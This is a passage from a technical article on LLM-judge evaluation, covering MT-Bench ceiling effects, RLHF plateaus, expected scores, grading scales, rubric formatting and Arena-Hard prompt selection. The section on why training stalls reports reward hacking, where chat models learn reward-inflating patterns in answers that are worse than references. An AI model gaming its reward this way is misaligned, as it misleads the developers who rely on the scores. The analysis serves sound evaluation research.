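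Training can also raise win rates while weakening other abilities. Meng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B instruct at several learning rates, which control how much the model changes at each step. At a moderate rate, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 26.0% to 44.6%, while accuracy on school maths fell only from 78.5% to 77.0% (measured differently from the earlier GSM8K figures). At twice that rate, the win rate reached 53.7%, but maths accuracy fell to 57.4% and MMLU from 61.7% to 54.9%. About two-thirds of the gain in win rate therefore came with little loss in these abilities, but the last nine points came with a large loss. Whether the model trained at the higher rate is better overall depends on how people use it.

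Users' votes provide some evidence that such gains can be real. SimPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate of Google's Gemma 2 9B from 51.1% to 72.4%, with almost no change in its maths or MMLU scores. On Chatbot Arena, the new model ranked 25th and the original 36th. Length and style can influence users too, and the new model's AlpacaEval answers were about 17% longer, but users who asked their own questions still agreed with the judge in rating the new model higher.

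The Gemma comparison does not include MT-Bench scores, and the Llama model whose MT-Bench score stayed flat has no Arena votes, so the evidence does not show that users noticed an improvement that MT-Bench scores did not reflect. It does show that a flat MT-Bench score is weak evidence that preference training has stopped working.

### Reasons that training stalls

A reward model is an imperfect substitute for human judgement, and a chat model can learn to exploit its mistakes. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation or reward hacking. The reward keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. This would fit the rising rewards and flat test results that Hou and colleagues found.

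Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance added 5 million training prompts to an original set of 1 million, but the model did no better (*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Its overall test score peaked at about 3,500 training steps and then declined. On about 90% of the new prompts, the reward model rated the chat model's answer above a reference answer chosen for its quality. When the researchers read the answers, they found that many with high rewards were worse than the reference and contained patterns that inflated the reward.

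How long the model kept improving depended on how the researchers calculated the reward. On tasks where a program could verify the answer, for example by running code, test scores improved throughout training. Where a reward model compared each answer with a known correct solution, scores improved until about step 2,800. Where there was no known solution, as in creative writing, scores improved until about step 2,100 and then fell. Most ordinary chat has no known solution either, so RLHF on chat may stall early even if the benchmark has no ceiling.

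Shen and colleagues also showed that changing the training could delay a plateau. They kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest rewards, which were harder for the model and less open to reward hacking. Performance levelled off after about 2,000 steps with the original training, but kept improving until step 4,000 on the same test set with the selected prompts. The test's scale evidently did not cause the first plateau, since the test could still measure improvement. Using 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10% made performance worse.

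Loss of diversity is another possible cause. In RLHF, a model learns from differences between answers, so it has less to learn from when its answers are nearly identical. Shen and colleagues found that the variety of answers declined continuously during training, and they consider this a critical limit on RLHF. Their evidence that it limits RLHF is weaker than their evidence on reward hacking. Their improved method preserved more variety in creative writing but reduced it in maths and coding, where the model also improved. Losing variety may be harmless when most of the answers the model stopped giving were wrong.

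Progress may also stall because the reward model stays the same while the chat model improves. A reward model that can tell a poor answer from a decent one may not be able to tell a good answer from an excellent one. Hou and colleagues kept the reward model fixed when they compared chat models of different sizes, which may be why the largest gained least.

Replacing the reward model can bring further gains. In the *SimPO* experiments, a stronger reward model raised Llama 3 8B instruct's AlpacaEval win rate from 44.7% to 53.7%, while its two MT-Bench scores stayed at 7.0 and 8.0. Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding training updates the judge along with the chat model. Between the first and third rounds, Llama 2 70B's agreement with human rankings of answer pairs rose from 78.7% to 81.7%. But the team ran only three rounds and expects the improvement to level off eventually.

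The training method matters too. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, trained models against PairRM, a small model that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. They report that repeated rounds of DPO tended to make models worse on other benchmarks, while their own method did not. Their method raised length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval by more than 11 points, to 28.5% for a Mistral model and 38.8% for a Llama 3 model. The decline under DPO looks more like over-optimisation than an effect of the scoring scale, because a ceiling would normally leave scores flat.

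### Tests that separate the explanations

Many papers on preference training report several automatic measures. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) uses AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, and *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) adds Arena-Hard. Using several measures helps, but a developer who finds a plateau can learn more from checks that would give different results if scores had reached the top of the scale than if the model had stopped improving.

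| Check | If the scale hides improvement | If improvement has stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Share of top marks | High before the curve flattens | May be low |
| Direct comparison of successive checkpoints | The newer one keeps winning | Wins and losses are about equal |
| Tests with checkable answers | Scores may keep rising | Scores are flat or falling |
| Harder prompts | The newer checkpoint scores clearly higher | Scores are still flat |
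| Blind votes by people | People prefer the newer checkpoint | People have no clear preference |

The share of answers that get top marks is the easiest check because it needs no new judgments. If a model gets 10 on only 15% of answers and its average stops rising, a ceiling can't be hiding much improvement. A high share means that a ceiling could be hiding improvement, but it doesn't show that the model improved. It helps to calculate the share separately for each category, since an overall average of 7 can include writing scores above 9.

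Sometimes the average score is low enough to rule out a ceiling effect. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 4.06 on MT-Bench before ordinary self-rewarding training, then 3.91 and 3.87, and 4.08 in a later round. Its length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate stayed between 2.6% and 3.9%. Since the score stayed near 4 and the win rate showed no lasting rise, the training itself seems to have achieved little.

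Comparing successive checkpoints head to head avoids the maximum score that limits single-answer grading. Yuan and colleagues did this with 256 prompts and GPT-4 as judge, showing it each pair in both orders and counting contradictory verdicts as ties. The second-round model won 55.5% of comparisons with the first and lost 11.7%, while the third-round model won 47.7% of comparisons with the second and lost 12.5%. The margin shrank from 43.8 to 35.2 points, so improvement may have slowed in a way that the nearly equal MT-Bench gains did not show. But the answers also grew longer each round, so comparing answers of similar length would be more convincing.

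Tests with checkable answers, such as maths problems, don't depend on a judge's preferences. If scores on these tests level off at the same time as the judge's scores, as in the study by Hou and colleagues, a ceiling on the judge's scale is less likely to explain the plateau. The tests are less useful when their results differ from the judge's, because maths and ordinary conversation call for different skills.

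Harder prompts lower the scores and leave more room for improvement. Shen and colleagues compared their new training method with the original on two versions of their test set, one with much harder prompts. For the larger of their two models, the original method scored 49.7 on the easier version and 34.0 on the harder one. The new method's advantage was 1.1 points on the easier version and 1.4 on the harder one, compared with 1.1 and 1.2 for the smaller model. A ceiling was apparently not reducing the advantage much on the easier version, as one would expect with scores around 50. If a ceiling is responsible for the plateau of a chat model that averages 9.5 out of 10, the advantage should be much larger on harder prompts.

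Human votes are the most direct evidence, but small experiments can detect only large differences. Yuan and colleagues judged answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and found that models from later training rounds had a larger advantage over the starting model. With 50 prompts and no ties, a model has to win roughly 65% of the comparisons for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Detecting a preference as small as 55% takes about 400 comparisons. In a larger human evaluation by Shen and colleagues, their new method raised the overall score from 64.4 to 67.6 (p = 0.01), but its 1.6-point gain in following instructions could easily have been noise (p = 0.39).

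## Getting more information from single-answer scores

A developer whose model averages 9.5 may try to get more information from the judge before paying for human votes. Several methods keep the same test prompts and still grade one answer at a time. Some change how the judge's output becomes a number, and others change the scale or the grading prompt.

### Expected scores

Before a language model writes a mark, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. A judge set to write its most likely mark throws away the other probabilities. The expected score uses them all, weighting each mark k by its probability P(k):

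expected score = Σ k × P(k)

Suppose a judge assigns 60% probability to a score of 9 and 40% to a score of 10 for one answer. The expected score is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 10 = 9.4. For a second answer, it assigns 90% to 9 and 10% to 10, which gives an expected score of 9.1. The judge would print a 9 for both, but the expected scores rank the first answer higher.

Averaging the marks from many runs would give nearly the same numbers if the judge picked its marks at random with these probabilities. However, it would take about 14 runs per answer for the expected gap of 0.3 to reach the usual 95% threshold, while computing the expected score takes only one. The developer needs access to the probabilities, which not every commercial service provides. If the judge writes an explanation first, as in MT-Bench, the probabilities depend on that explanation, and another run might produce an explanation that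 supports a different mark.

The benefit is smaller for a benchmark average, because averaging over many turns removes much of the run-to-run noise. By Anand's estimates for MT-Bench with 80 prompts and one judge, removing all of this noise would lower the minimum detectable difference only from 0.54 to 0.53. The benefit is larger when the judge always prints its most likely mark. If every answer from one model were like the first example and every answer from another were like the second, both models' printed marks would average 9.0, however many prompts the benchmark had.

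G-Eval, a 2023 method for grading generated text, already weighted marks by their probabilities. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that these probabilities may not add up to 1, because the judge also assigns some probability to tokens that are not marks. If a judge puts 50% on 9, 30% on 10 and 20% on other tokens, the weighted sum is 7.5, lower than either mark. Dividing by the 80% assigned to marks gives 9.375. TrustJudge makes the probabilities add up to 1 and also has the judge use a finer scale, such as 100 points instead of five.

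The researchers tested the method on about 10,800 pairs of answers to MT-Bench and Arena-Hard questions. They counted a conflict whenever a judge's single-answer scores and its side-by-side verdict disagreed, including when only one of them was a tie. With Llama-3.1-70B as judge, printed marks conflicted with the verdict in 23.3% of pairs, G-Eval-style scores in 15.8% and TrustJudge scores in 14.9%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 28.0%, 23.2% and 22.6%. Most of TrustJudge's improvement over printed marks therefore came from using the probabilities, which G-Eval-style scores also do.

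Some of the reduction in conflicts may not reflect any new information, because expected scores rarely tie and so avoid conflicts in which the marks tied but the verdict did not. Breaking those ties with a coin toss would also resolve about half of these conflicts. The scores also came only slightly closer to the human-checked reference marks. GPT-4o's TrustJudge score was the closer one in 50.3% of cases on the five-point scale and 55.6% on the 100-point scale. Wang and colleagues also balanced their data so that every mark was equally common, unlike a benchmark where most answers get a 9 or 10.

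Girrbach and colleagues made a fairer comparison by breaking ties between printed marks at random. They asked judges for a mark from 1 to 10 with no explanation, and checked how often the preferred answer in a pair got the higher score. The table shows this accuracy for printed marks and for expected scores.

| Judge | MT-Bench pairs | Tülu pairs | Average of ten collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 65% → 67% | 72% → 75% | 74% → 80% |
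| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% → 67% | 73% → 75% | 76% → 80% |
| Selene-1 70B | 65% → 68% | 75% → 77% | 78% → 82% |
| Qwen3 14B | 65% → 57% | 73% → 54% | 74% → 64% |

Three judges improved by 4 to 6 percentage points on average, but by only 2 or 3 on the MT-Bench and Tülu pairs. The Tülu pairs are the more relevant test for a ceiling effect, because the researchers had found scores crowded near the top in that collection. Expected scores recovered only a few of the lost differences there.

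Qwen3 14B became much worse. Girrbach and colleagues attribute this to poorly calibrated probabilities, which don't reflect how good an answer is according to the model's internal signals. Another possible cause is the way a model writes numbers. If it writes 10 as two tokens, a 1 followed by a 0, a calculation that uses only the next token will count a likely 10 as a likely 1. This is worth checking when using expected scores, since it would give the best answers some of the lowest scores.

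When a judge outputs a 10 for nearly every answer, expected scores can still separate some of them. If the judge puts 97% probability on 10 and 3% on 9, the expected score is 9.97. With 99% on 10 and 1% on 9, it is 9.99. Small gaps like this can be informative. Selene-1 had the highest accuracy of the four judges, although its expected scores varied little. But expected scores can't exceed 10, and the gaps shrink towards zero as the probability of a 10 approaches 100%. The gaps may also reflect the judge's uncertainty rather than the answer's quality. A judge that splits its probability equally between 8 and 10 gives the same expected score as one that puts all of it on 9.

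Girrbach and colleagues tried two other ways to use what the judge calculates internally. First, they asked the judge whether the answer was good and used the probability of "yes" as the score. Most of these scores were close to 0 or 1, so this method also has a ceiling. Second, they trained a small classifier, called a probe, on the judge's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing the answer). Probes raised Qwen3 14B's average accuracy from 74% with printed marks to 78%, which suggests that the activations contain useful information that the model's probabilities do not show. A probe requires access to the judge's internals and a set of better and worse answers to train on, and it may learn features of those answers that have little to do with quality.

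### Scales with more marks

A longer scale has more scores between very good and perfect, but judges often don't use them. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini answer the 500 Arena-Hard prompts and then grade its own answers on 13 different scales. Its average score was 97.4% of the maximum on a scale from 0 to 5 and 93.3% on a scale from 0 to 10. Longer scales didn't lower it further: the average was 93.3% on 0 to 100 and 93.9% on 0 to 1,000.

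Changing from a five-point to a ten-point scale therefore left about four percentage points more room below the maximum score, and making the scale a hundred times longer added no more. GPT-5-mini may score its own answers too highly, so another model might have a lower average. But a lower average would not by itself mean that the judge was distinguishing more answers.

Judges also seem to prefer round numbers. Kim and colleagues tried scales from 6.0 to 7.0 and from 6.2 to 7.2, converted the scores to percentages of the range, and compared them with the scores on the 0-to-5 scale. Scores moved by more than 10 percentage points for 11.6% of the Arena-Hard answers on the first scale and 96.6% on the second. A judge that gave excellent answers a 7 on both scales would produce this difference, because 7 is the top of the first scale but only 80% of the way up the second.

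In the experiment with four answers per prompt described earlier, GPT-5 used only about 20 of the marks between 0 and 100. Claude Haiku 4.5 used even fewer in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), where it graded Thai bar exam essays on a scale with half-points. In a subset of 15 scores, it gave only 3.5 and 7.5. Across 150 scores, it also gave a few 1.5s and 5.5s. Its written explanations were still coherent legal analyses, so reading them would not have revealed the problem.

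More marks reduce ties, but the extra distinctions are only sometimes useful. Girrbach and colleagues had judges score answers from 22 models to each of 1,000 prompts, then compared the rankings with GPT-5-mini's. Going from five marks to ten raised the rank correlation from 0.35 to 0.38 for Phi-4, left it at 0.30 for Llama 3.3 70B and lowered it from 0.42 to 0.40 for Selene-1. Using the judges' probabilities to compute expected scores on the ten-point scale helped more, raising the correlations to 0.42, 0.45 and 0.48 respectively.

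Combining expected scores with a 100-point scale gave mixed results in the *TrustJudge* experiments. Adding the finer scale reduced conflicts from 25.5% to 24.0% of pairs with GPT-4o but increased them from 17.1% to 17.9% with Llama-3.1-70B. *TrustJudge* still reports that finer scales reduced conflicts overall, but as with expected scores, part of the reduction may come from having fewer ties.

LLM judges' agreement with people also depends on the scale. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six LLM judges score 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The researchers compared the two groups' averages using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the scores match and falls if one group is consistently more generous, even when both rank the answers the same way.

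| Scale | Agreement on all 150 items | Agreement on 25 MT-Bench items |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.517 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.570 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.470 |

The 0-to-5 scale was best overall and the 0-to-10 scale was worst, but on MT-Bench the 0-to-10 scale was best. With only 25 MT-Bench items, the differences between 0.47 and 0.57 could easily be due to chance. Raters could also give fractional scores on every scale, so the experiment tested the effect of the scale's endpoints more than the effect of the number of available scores. It gives no clear reason to abandon MT-Bench's ten-point scale or to expect much from a 100-point one.

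A developer considering a 100-point scale instead of a 10-point one can test it on answers that already get a 10. The longer scale adds information if the judge spreads these answers between 90 and 100 and careful readers prefer the 98s to the 93s. It doesn't if nearly all of them get 95, or if readers can't tell the difference.

### MT-Bench's own grading prompt

The grading prompt can matter more than the number of judges. Anand's estimates given earlier came from a general 0-to-5 rubric. For comparison, Anand scored answers to MT-Bench prompts with the benchmark's own protocol, which includes a prompt template, a 1-to-10 scale, and GPT-4's reference answers for maths, reasoning and coding.

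One judge often returned empty replies to the longer native prompts, so Anand dropped it and compared the protocols on the 38 systems, 33 prompts and eight judges they had in common.

| Measure | General rubric | Native protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Share of score variance due to differences between systems | 4.8% | 8.4% |
| Reliability with one judge and 30 prompts | 0.483 | 0.685 |
| Reliability limit for one judge | 0.623 | 0.798 |
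| Judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 (30 prompts, three runs) | 18 | 3 |
| Minimum detectable difference with 30 prompts (0–5 scale) | 0.61 | 0.56 |

The first four rows show a large improvement, but the last one, which depends only on the error, hardly changes. The figures imply that the error variance fell by about a sixth and the variance between systems roughly doubled, so the native protocol helped mainly by moving the systems' scores further apart. The same difference in quality would then produce a score gap about 1.4 times as large, which is easier to detect even though the noise is nearly the same. The doubling is a rough estimate, because Anand's uncertainty about the variance between systems is larger than the variance itself.

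Anand changed the template, the scale and the reference answers together, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them helped. The references are a plausible cause, since they had already helped GPT-4 catch wrong answers in the 2023 maths test. If they account for most of the gain, the native protocol may be much better at telling models apart on maths and coding but no better at judging a travel blog post. Testing every combination of the three changes would take eight versions of the experiment, and Anand would need to report the scores by category.

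The native protocol needs no extra judge calls, so there is little reason to replace it with a general rubric. But it does not solve the ceiling effect, because its scores still stop at 10 and it is presumably close to the protocol under which Qwen2.5-72B scored 9.35.

### Describing the marks and showing a model answer

An anchored rubric describes what an answer must do to earn each score. MT-Bench's prompt has no such descriptions, so adding them is an obvious fix. For instance, a 10 might require an answer that an expert editor would leave unchanged, while an answer that needs a small correction would get a 9. This would lower scores and make room at the top of the scale, but it would add information only if the judge could distinguish the two kinds of answer.

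Describing the marks does not always stop scores from crowding near the top. The two Qwen3 judges in the research-level maths experiment had a description of the marks and still scored most solutions near 10. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025), the judges had a description of every mark from 1 to 5, and DeepSeek-V3 still gave a 5 to more than half of the answers in two benchmarks of varied instructions. Every prompt in that study included the descriptions, so it can't show whether the crowding would have been worse without them.

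The study shows that judges are sensitive to how a rubric presents the marks. The researchers got the idea while testing a financial advice assistant, when they added one example of a 4-point answer and the marks of unrelated answers changed. They then reversed the order of the descriptions, shuffled them, or replaced the numbers with letter grades or Roman numerals. All the judges ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output.

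Listing the score descriptions from 5 down to 1 changed 23% of GPT-4o's marks on MT-Bench answers, by an average of 0.26 points across all answers. Using Roman numerals changed 52% of Qwen3-32B's marks. But the reversed order slightly raised GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores on both benchmarks that had them, from 0.567 to 0.584 and from 0.553 to 0.575. Random order tended to make the judges less accurate, and the best format differed from judge to judge. A developer who changes the rubric needs to rescore older models with the new version, because a gain of a few tenths of a point could come from the formatting.

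Adding a reference answer had a larger effect. When Li, Dou and colleagues gave GPT-4o an answer labelled as worth 5 out of 5, about 45% of its marks changed on each of the two benchmarks with human scores. For some judges, references labelled 1 to 4 tended to pull marks towards the label. The reference labelled 5 distorted marks less and gave the best or nearly the best agreement with human scores. GPT-4o's rank correlation rose from 0.567 to 0.605 on one benchmark and from 0.553 to 0.634 on the other, although the higher figures also used a majority vote over three runs.

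Showing the judge a reference answer that would earn full marks may help because it reveals what the answer being scored has left out, which is easy to miss when reading that answer alone. The judge might then give an 8 instead of a 10.

Grading against a reference answer works only while the reference is better than the answers being graded. The judge has no higher mark for an answer that is better than the reference, so the reference's quality becomes the new ceiling. A reference that GPT-4 wrote in 2023 is unlikely to help separate the best models of 2026 on open-ended requests. It could even hurt if the judge marks down better answers for differing from it. Developers would have to replace the references as models improve and rescore the older models each time.

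### Rescaling the scores

A benchmark can also spread out its published scores with a linear formula, but this doesn't make differences between models easier to detect. If it subtracted 5 from every average and doubled the result, models with averages of 9.0 and 9.3 would score 8.0 and 8.6, so the gap would double from 0.3 to 0.6. The noise would double too, and a minimum detectable difference of 0.97 would become 1.94. The gap would still be about 31% of the minimum detectable difference.

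The same is true of any linear rescaling, which multiplies every score by one positive constant and adds another constant. It preserves the order of the models and the relative sizes of the gaps. Models that tied still tie, and confidence intervals that overlapped still overlap. Girrbach and colleagues note that expected scores can be scaled and shifted without changing their order, and consider this a solution to marks that cluster near the top. Rescaling does make the scores easier to read, but the useful information comes from the probabilities.

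Linear rescaling can also make a benchmark look more precise than it is. If a judge moved every mark halfway towards 9, the minimum detectable difference would halve, but so would every difference between models. Anand therefore warns against comparing the noise of two benchmarks in raw points, because compressed scores seem less noisy.

The *TrustJudge* formula converts scores from a long scale to a short one by multiplying by the ratio of their ranges, but it leaves out a constant that should be added. For a conversion from a 1 to 100 scale to a 1 to 5 scale, the missing constant is about 0.96, so a score of 100 becomes 4.04 instead of 5. Every answer loses the same amount, so this doesn't affect comparisons between answers, but the scores would be too low to compare directly with human marks.

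Converting a judge's old scores to a new scale also can't reliably predict what it would have given if asked to use that scale. Multiplying a score out of 5 by 20 gives a number out of 100 but adds no new distinctions, and a judge asked for a score out of 100 may judge the answer differently. Li, Zhao and colleagues compared each judge's scores across their three scales and found an average intraclass correlation of only 0.74 on MT-Bench, against at least 0.94 on the benchmarks for sentence similarity and toxic language.

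Rescaling can change a ranking when a developer combines several judges. If one judge gives scores from 2 to 10 and another only from 8 to 10, the first has more influence on their average. Giving both judges' scores the same spread before averaging makes their influence more equal, but it may also give more weight to a judge whose small score differences are mostly noise.

A curved formula can stretch the top of the scale more than the rest. With the logistic curve used earlier, converting averages of 8.93, 9.57 and 9.84 back to latent quality would make the two gains between them equal. But the result depends on having the right curve, and the conversion stretches the noise along with the gains. If two models earn a 10 on every turn, any formula will give them the same score.

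## Harder prompts and successor benchmarks

When a judge gives two models a 10 on every turn, a developer can try to separate them with harder questions. More of the answers will then contain failures, which should lower the scores if the judge detects the failures.

Suppose a judge gives an answer 10 if it finds no fault and 4 if it recognises a failure. On easy prompts, model A fails 4% of the time and model B fails 2%. If the judge catches every failure, their averages are 9.76 and 9.88, a gap of 0.12. On harder prompts, A fails 40% of the time and B fails 20%, so their averages fall to 7.6 and 8.8 and the gap grows to 1.2. But if the judge catches only one in ten failures on the harder prompts, the averages are again 9.76 and 9.88, and the harder prompts separate the models no better than the easy ones.

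Judges miss failures on hard prompts, as the research-level maths experiment showed. LMSYS found something similar when it compared two judges on Arena-Hard. GPT-4 Turbo gave much lower scores to responses with errors that led to a wrong answer. Claude 3 Opus sometimes overlooked smaller errors and tended to treat those it found as minor. The difference was clearest in coding and maths, where a small error can make the whole answer wrong.

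*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), a fuller account of Arena-Hard, reports results from two more judges on the same prompts. Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro separated almost the same share of model pairs, 81.6% and 82.1%, but agreement with Chatbot Arena's rankings was only 65.6% for Llama, compared with 84.8% for Gemini. A weak judge can therefore separate models confidently on hard prompts and still often rank them in the wrong order.

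### Choosing the Arena-Hard prompts

Arena-Hard started from 200,000 queries that users had typed into Chatbot Arena. After duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English queries were removed, a program converted each remaining query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then grouped queries with similar numbers, which produced more than 4,000 topics.

GPT-4 Turbo scored each query from 0 to 7, with one point for each of these criteria that it met:

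- it asks for a specific output
- it requires knowledge of a particular field
- it has several parts or levels of reasoning
- it requires active problem-solving
- it calls for creativity
- the answer has to be technically accurate
- it relates to a real-world use

The greeting "Yo, what up my brother" scored 0. A question about who was president of the United States in 1975 scored 4, because it is specific, factual and realistic, but easy. A physics problem about an accelerating aeroplane scored 6, and a request for a program that counts the faces in each frame of a video scored 7. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, scored a sample of 75,000 queries and gave only 17.9% of them 6 or more.

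The last step was to choose 250 topics with high average scores and take two random prompts from each, for a total of 500. The two accounts give different cut-offs. LMSYS describes 250 topics with an average of at least 6, while Li, Chiang and colleagues say that they dropped prompts below 6 and topics with an average below 5, then drew 250 topics at random from the more than 500 that remained. To check the scoring, they compared GPT-4 Turbo's labels for 200 queries with the majority vote of three other models and found 85.6% agreement. This shows that the models apply the criteria similarly, but it doesn't establish that the chosen prompts are hard.

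A more direct check used pairs of models in which one was known to be stronger. The team took 50 prompts at each score from 0 to 7, collected answers from GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, and had GPT-4 Turbo pick the better answer to each prompt. GPT-4's win rate rose with the prompt score. GPT-4 Turbo had also helped score the prompts and may favour answers from its own family, but that can't explain the whole pattern, because the same trend appeared when Claude 3 Sonnet faced the smaller Claude 3 Haiku and when Mistral Large faced Mixtral. With 50 prompts per score, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the overall trend is better evidence than the win rate at any one score.

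The criteria also change what the benchmark measures. Under the stricter rule for individual prompts, a prompt must meet at least six of the seven criteria. A request for a travel blog post that needs neither problem-solving nor technical accuracy can score at most 5, so it would be excluded however hard it is to write well. LMSYS describes the final set as mostly technical problem-solving. A developer whose RLHF run improved the model's everyday writing might see little of that improvement on Arena-Hard, even though the scale leaves plenty of room for higher scores.

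### Separating difficulty from format

Arena-Hard's lead over MT-Bench in separability (87.4% against 22.6%) could come from harder prompts, more judgments or the pairwise format. Li, Chiang and colleagues ran two experiments that help distinguish these causes. The first kept the comparison format but replaced the selected prompts with random ones from the same source. The second applied the same selection method to WildChat, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT, to produce a 250-prompt benchmark called Wild-Hard.

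| Prompts | Separability | Agreement with Chatbot Arena | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard, 500 prompts | 80.5% | 84.2% | 94.7% |
| Random Chatbot Arena prompts, first 500 | 74.7% | 57.5% | 64.7% |
| Random Chatbot Arena prompts, second 500 | 76.3% | 66.1% | 72.5% |
| Wild-Hard, 250 prompts | 86.7% | 88.6% | 91.5% |
| Random WildChat prompts, 250 | 75.6% | 36.4% | 45.5% |

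(Arena-Hard's separability is lower here than 87.4% because the judge saw each pair of answers in only one order.)

Random prompts from Chatbot Arena already separated about 75% of model pairs, and selecting harder ones added only about five percentage points. Most of the improvement over MT-Bench's 22.6% therefore probably came from the comparison format and the larger number of judgments. Selecting harder prompts mattered much more for ranking the models correctly, since the judge's results contradicted users' votes far more often with random prompts.

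This is a little surprising, because the random prompts should resemble the ones users voted on more closely than the selected prompts do. One possible explanation is that most models answer an easy prompt adequately, so the judge chooses a winner by length or formatting. On a hard prompt, one answer is more likely to contain a mistake that the judge can find.

Anand tested the prompts without the comparison format. The nine judges used the same general rubric for prompts from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval 2 and a set that Anand compiled. The table shows how much of the variance in the marks came from differences between systems. The last column gives the number of current judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 with 30 prompts and three runs.

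| Prompt set | Prompts used | Share due to systems, all systems | Share due to systems, ten frontier models | Judges needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 17 | 19.2% | 15.7% | 1 |
| Anand's selected prompts | 30 | 16.6% | 1.9% | 1 |
| MT-Bench | 42 | 4.5% | 2.8% | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 32 | 4.1% | 4.2% | 3 |

Arena-Hard's advantage over MT-Bench was larger among the ten frontier models than among all the systems. Since the judges and the rubric were the same, the advantage must come from the prompts or from chance in choosing them. With 30 prompts and one judge, the minimum detectable difference was slightly higher on Arena-Hard (0.71 points) than on MT-Bench (0.63), but the systems' scores were also further apart on Arena-Hard. Relative to that spread, Arena-Hard could detect a smaller lead, at 1.57 standard deviations of the systems' scores compared with 2.67 on MT-Bench.

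Chance is a concern because Anand used only 17 of the 500 Arena-Hard prompts, for budget reasons. A few prompts on which the systems happened to differ sharply could raise the share a lot. For the same reason, Anand is least willing to make claims about this prompt set. The experiment supports the idea that better prompts help single-answer grading, but the 15.7% for frontier models needs to be replicated with a few hundred prompts.

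### Selecting prompts that separate systems

Arena-Hard's criteria describe features that a good test prompt should have. Anand instead built a set by trying 71 prompts on five systems and keeping those on which the systems' scores differed most.

The 71 prompts fell into four groups. In 24, the user made a false assumption or asked for something plausible but unsafe. Another 18 combined several requirements that affected one another, 16 had a format or length rule that a judge could check, and 13 had a factual or arithmetic answer. GPT-4.1 scored every answer twice on a scale of 0 to 5.

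Anand kept a prompt if the variance between the five systems' scores was at least 1. Scores of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 4 would fail this test, while 5, 5, 4, 3 and 2 would pass. Of the 71 prompts, 38 passed, and the main study used 30 of them.

Across all systems, differences between systems accounted for 16.6% of the variance on these prompts, almost as much as on Arena-Hard. The variance between systems was about ten times as large as on MT-Bench. But the interactions between systems and prompts also grew, because prompts that separate systems may rank them differently. For example, a system that handles false assumptions well may ignore length limits.

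Among the ten frontier models, the share fell to 1.9%, the lowest of the four sets. The selected prompts probably exposed mistakes that weaker models still made but the best ones no longer did. A developer comparing two strong checkpoints should therefore choose prompts by trying them on models of about that strength, and repeat the selection as the models improve. Trying more models and running the judge more times would also help, because a prompt can be selected when a few scores are unusually high or low by chance.

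The result is open to a charge of circularity, because the prompts were chosen for separating systems. Anand agrees that some of the result was guaranteed and ran two checks to see whether it extended beyond the judge and systems used to select the prompts.

Anand first checked whether the prompts just suited the preferences of GPT-4.1, which was not one of the nine judges in the main study. If so, their advantage over MT-Bench should be largest with other OpenAI judges. But the share of variance due to systems was 3.16 times its MT-Bench value with OpenAI judges and 3.82 times with Anthropic judges, so the advantage does not seem to depend on the preferences of OpenAI models.

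The second check split the systems into random halves and ranked the prompts by how well they separated the systems in each half. The two rankings correlated at 0.757, compared with 0.597 for MT-Bench and 0.551 for Arena-Hard, so prompts that separated one group of systems tended to separate another. The 95% range was wide, from 0.413 to 0.893. Both halves covered a broad range of ability, so this check can't show that the prompts separate frontier models, and the 1.9% suggests that they mostly don't.

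Another advantage of the selected prompts was that longer answers did not tend to get higher marks. The correlation between length and marks was about zero on Anand's prompts, many of which limited the length or format of the answer, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 on the public benchmarks. A developer could set similar limits without selecting prompts by variance. However, the set does not represent what people ask chatbots, and Anand presents it only as a measuring instrument.

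### Successors and their top scores

Two other successors to MT-Bench appeared in 2024. WildBench also uses challenging tasks from real users, but gives the judge a checklist for each task, which should make failures easier to recognise. Unlike Arena-Hard, which has no follow-up questions, MT-Bench-101 keeps the multi-turn format, with 1,388 conversations covering 13 kinds of task.

Arena-Hard's scores show how quickly the best models can bunch together on a new benchmark. In LMSYS's April 2024 leaderboard, two versions of GPT-4 Turbo won 82.6% and 78.0% of comparisons with the baseline, an early version of GPT-4. Claude 3 Opus came third with 60.4%, and the fifth-best model had 46.8%. In a leaderboard that Li, Chiang and colleagues published later that year, the top five ranged only from 79.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 77.6% for Athene-70B, and their confidence intervals overlapped. (The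 model that had scored 82.6% was not in the later table.)

The top scores did not stay bunched together. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* lists average ratings for 72 models on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two leaders from the previous table, both have about 0.67. OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, which came out in September 2024 and reason at length before answering, have 0.78 and 0.79. These ratings can't be compared directly with the 79.3%, which is a win rate. But the new models are clearly ahead of the earlier leaders, so the prompts could still be used to measure improvement when the top scores had seemed stuck.

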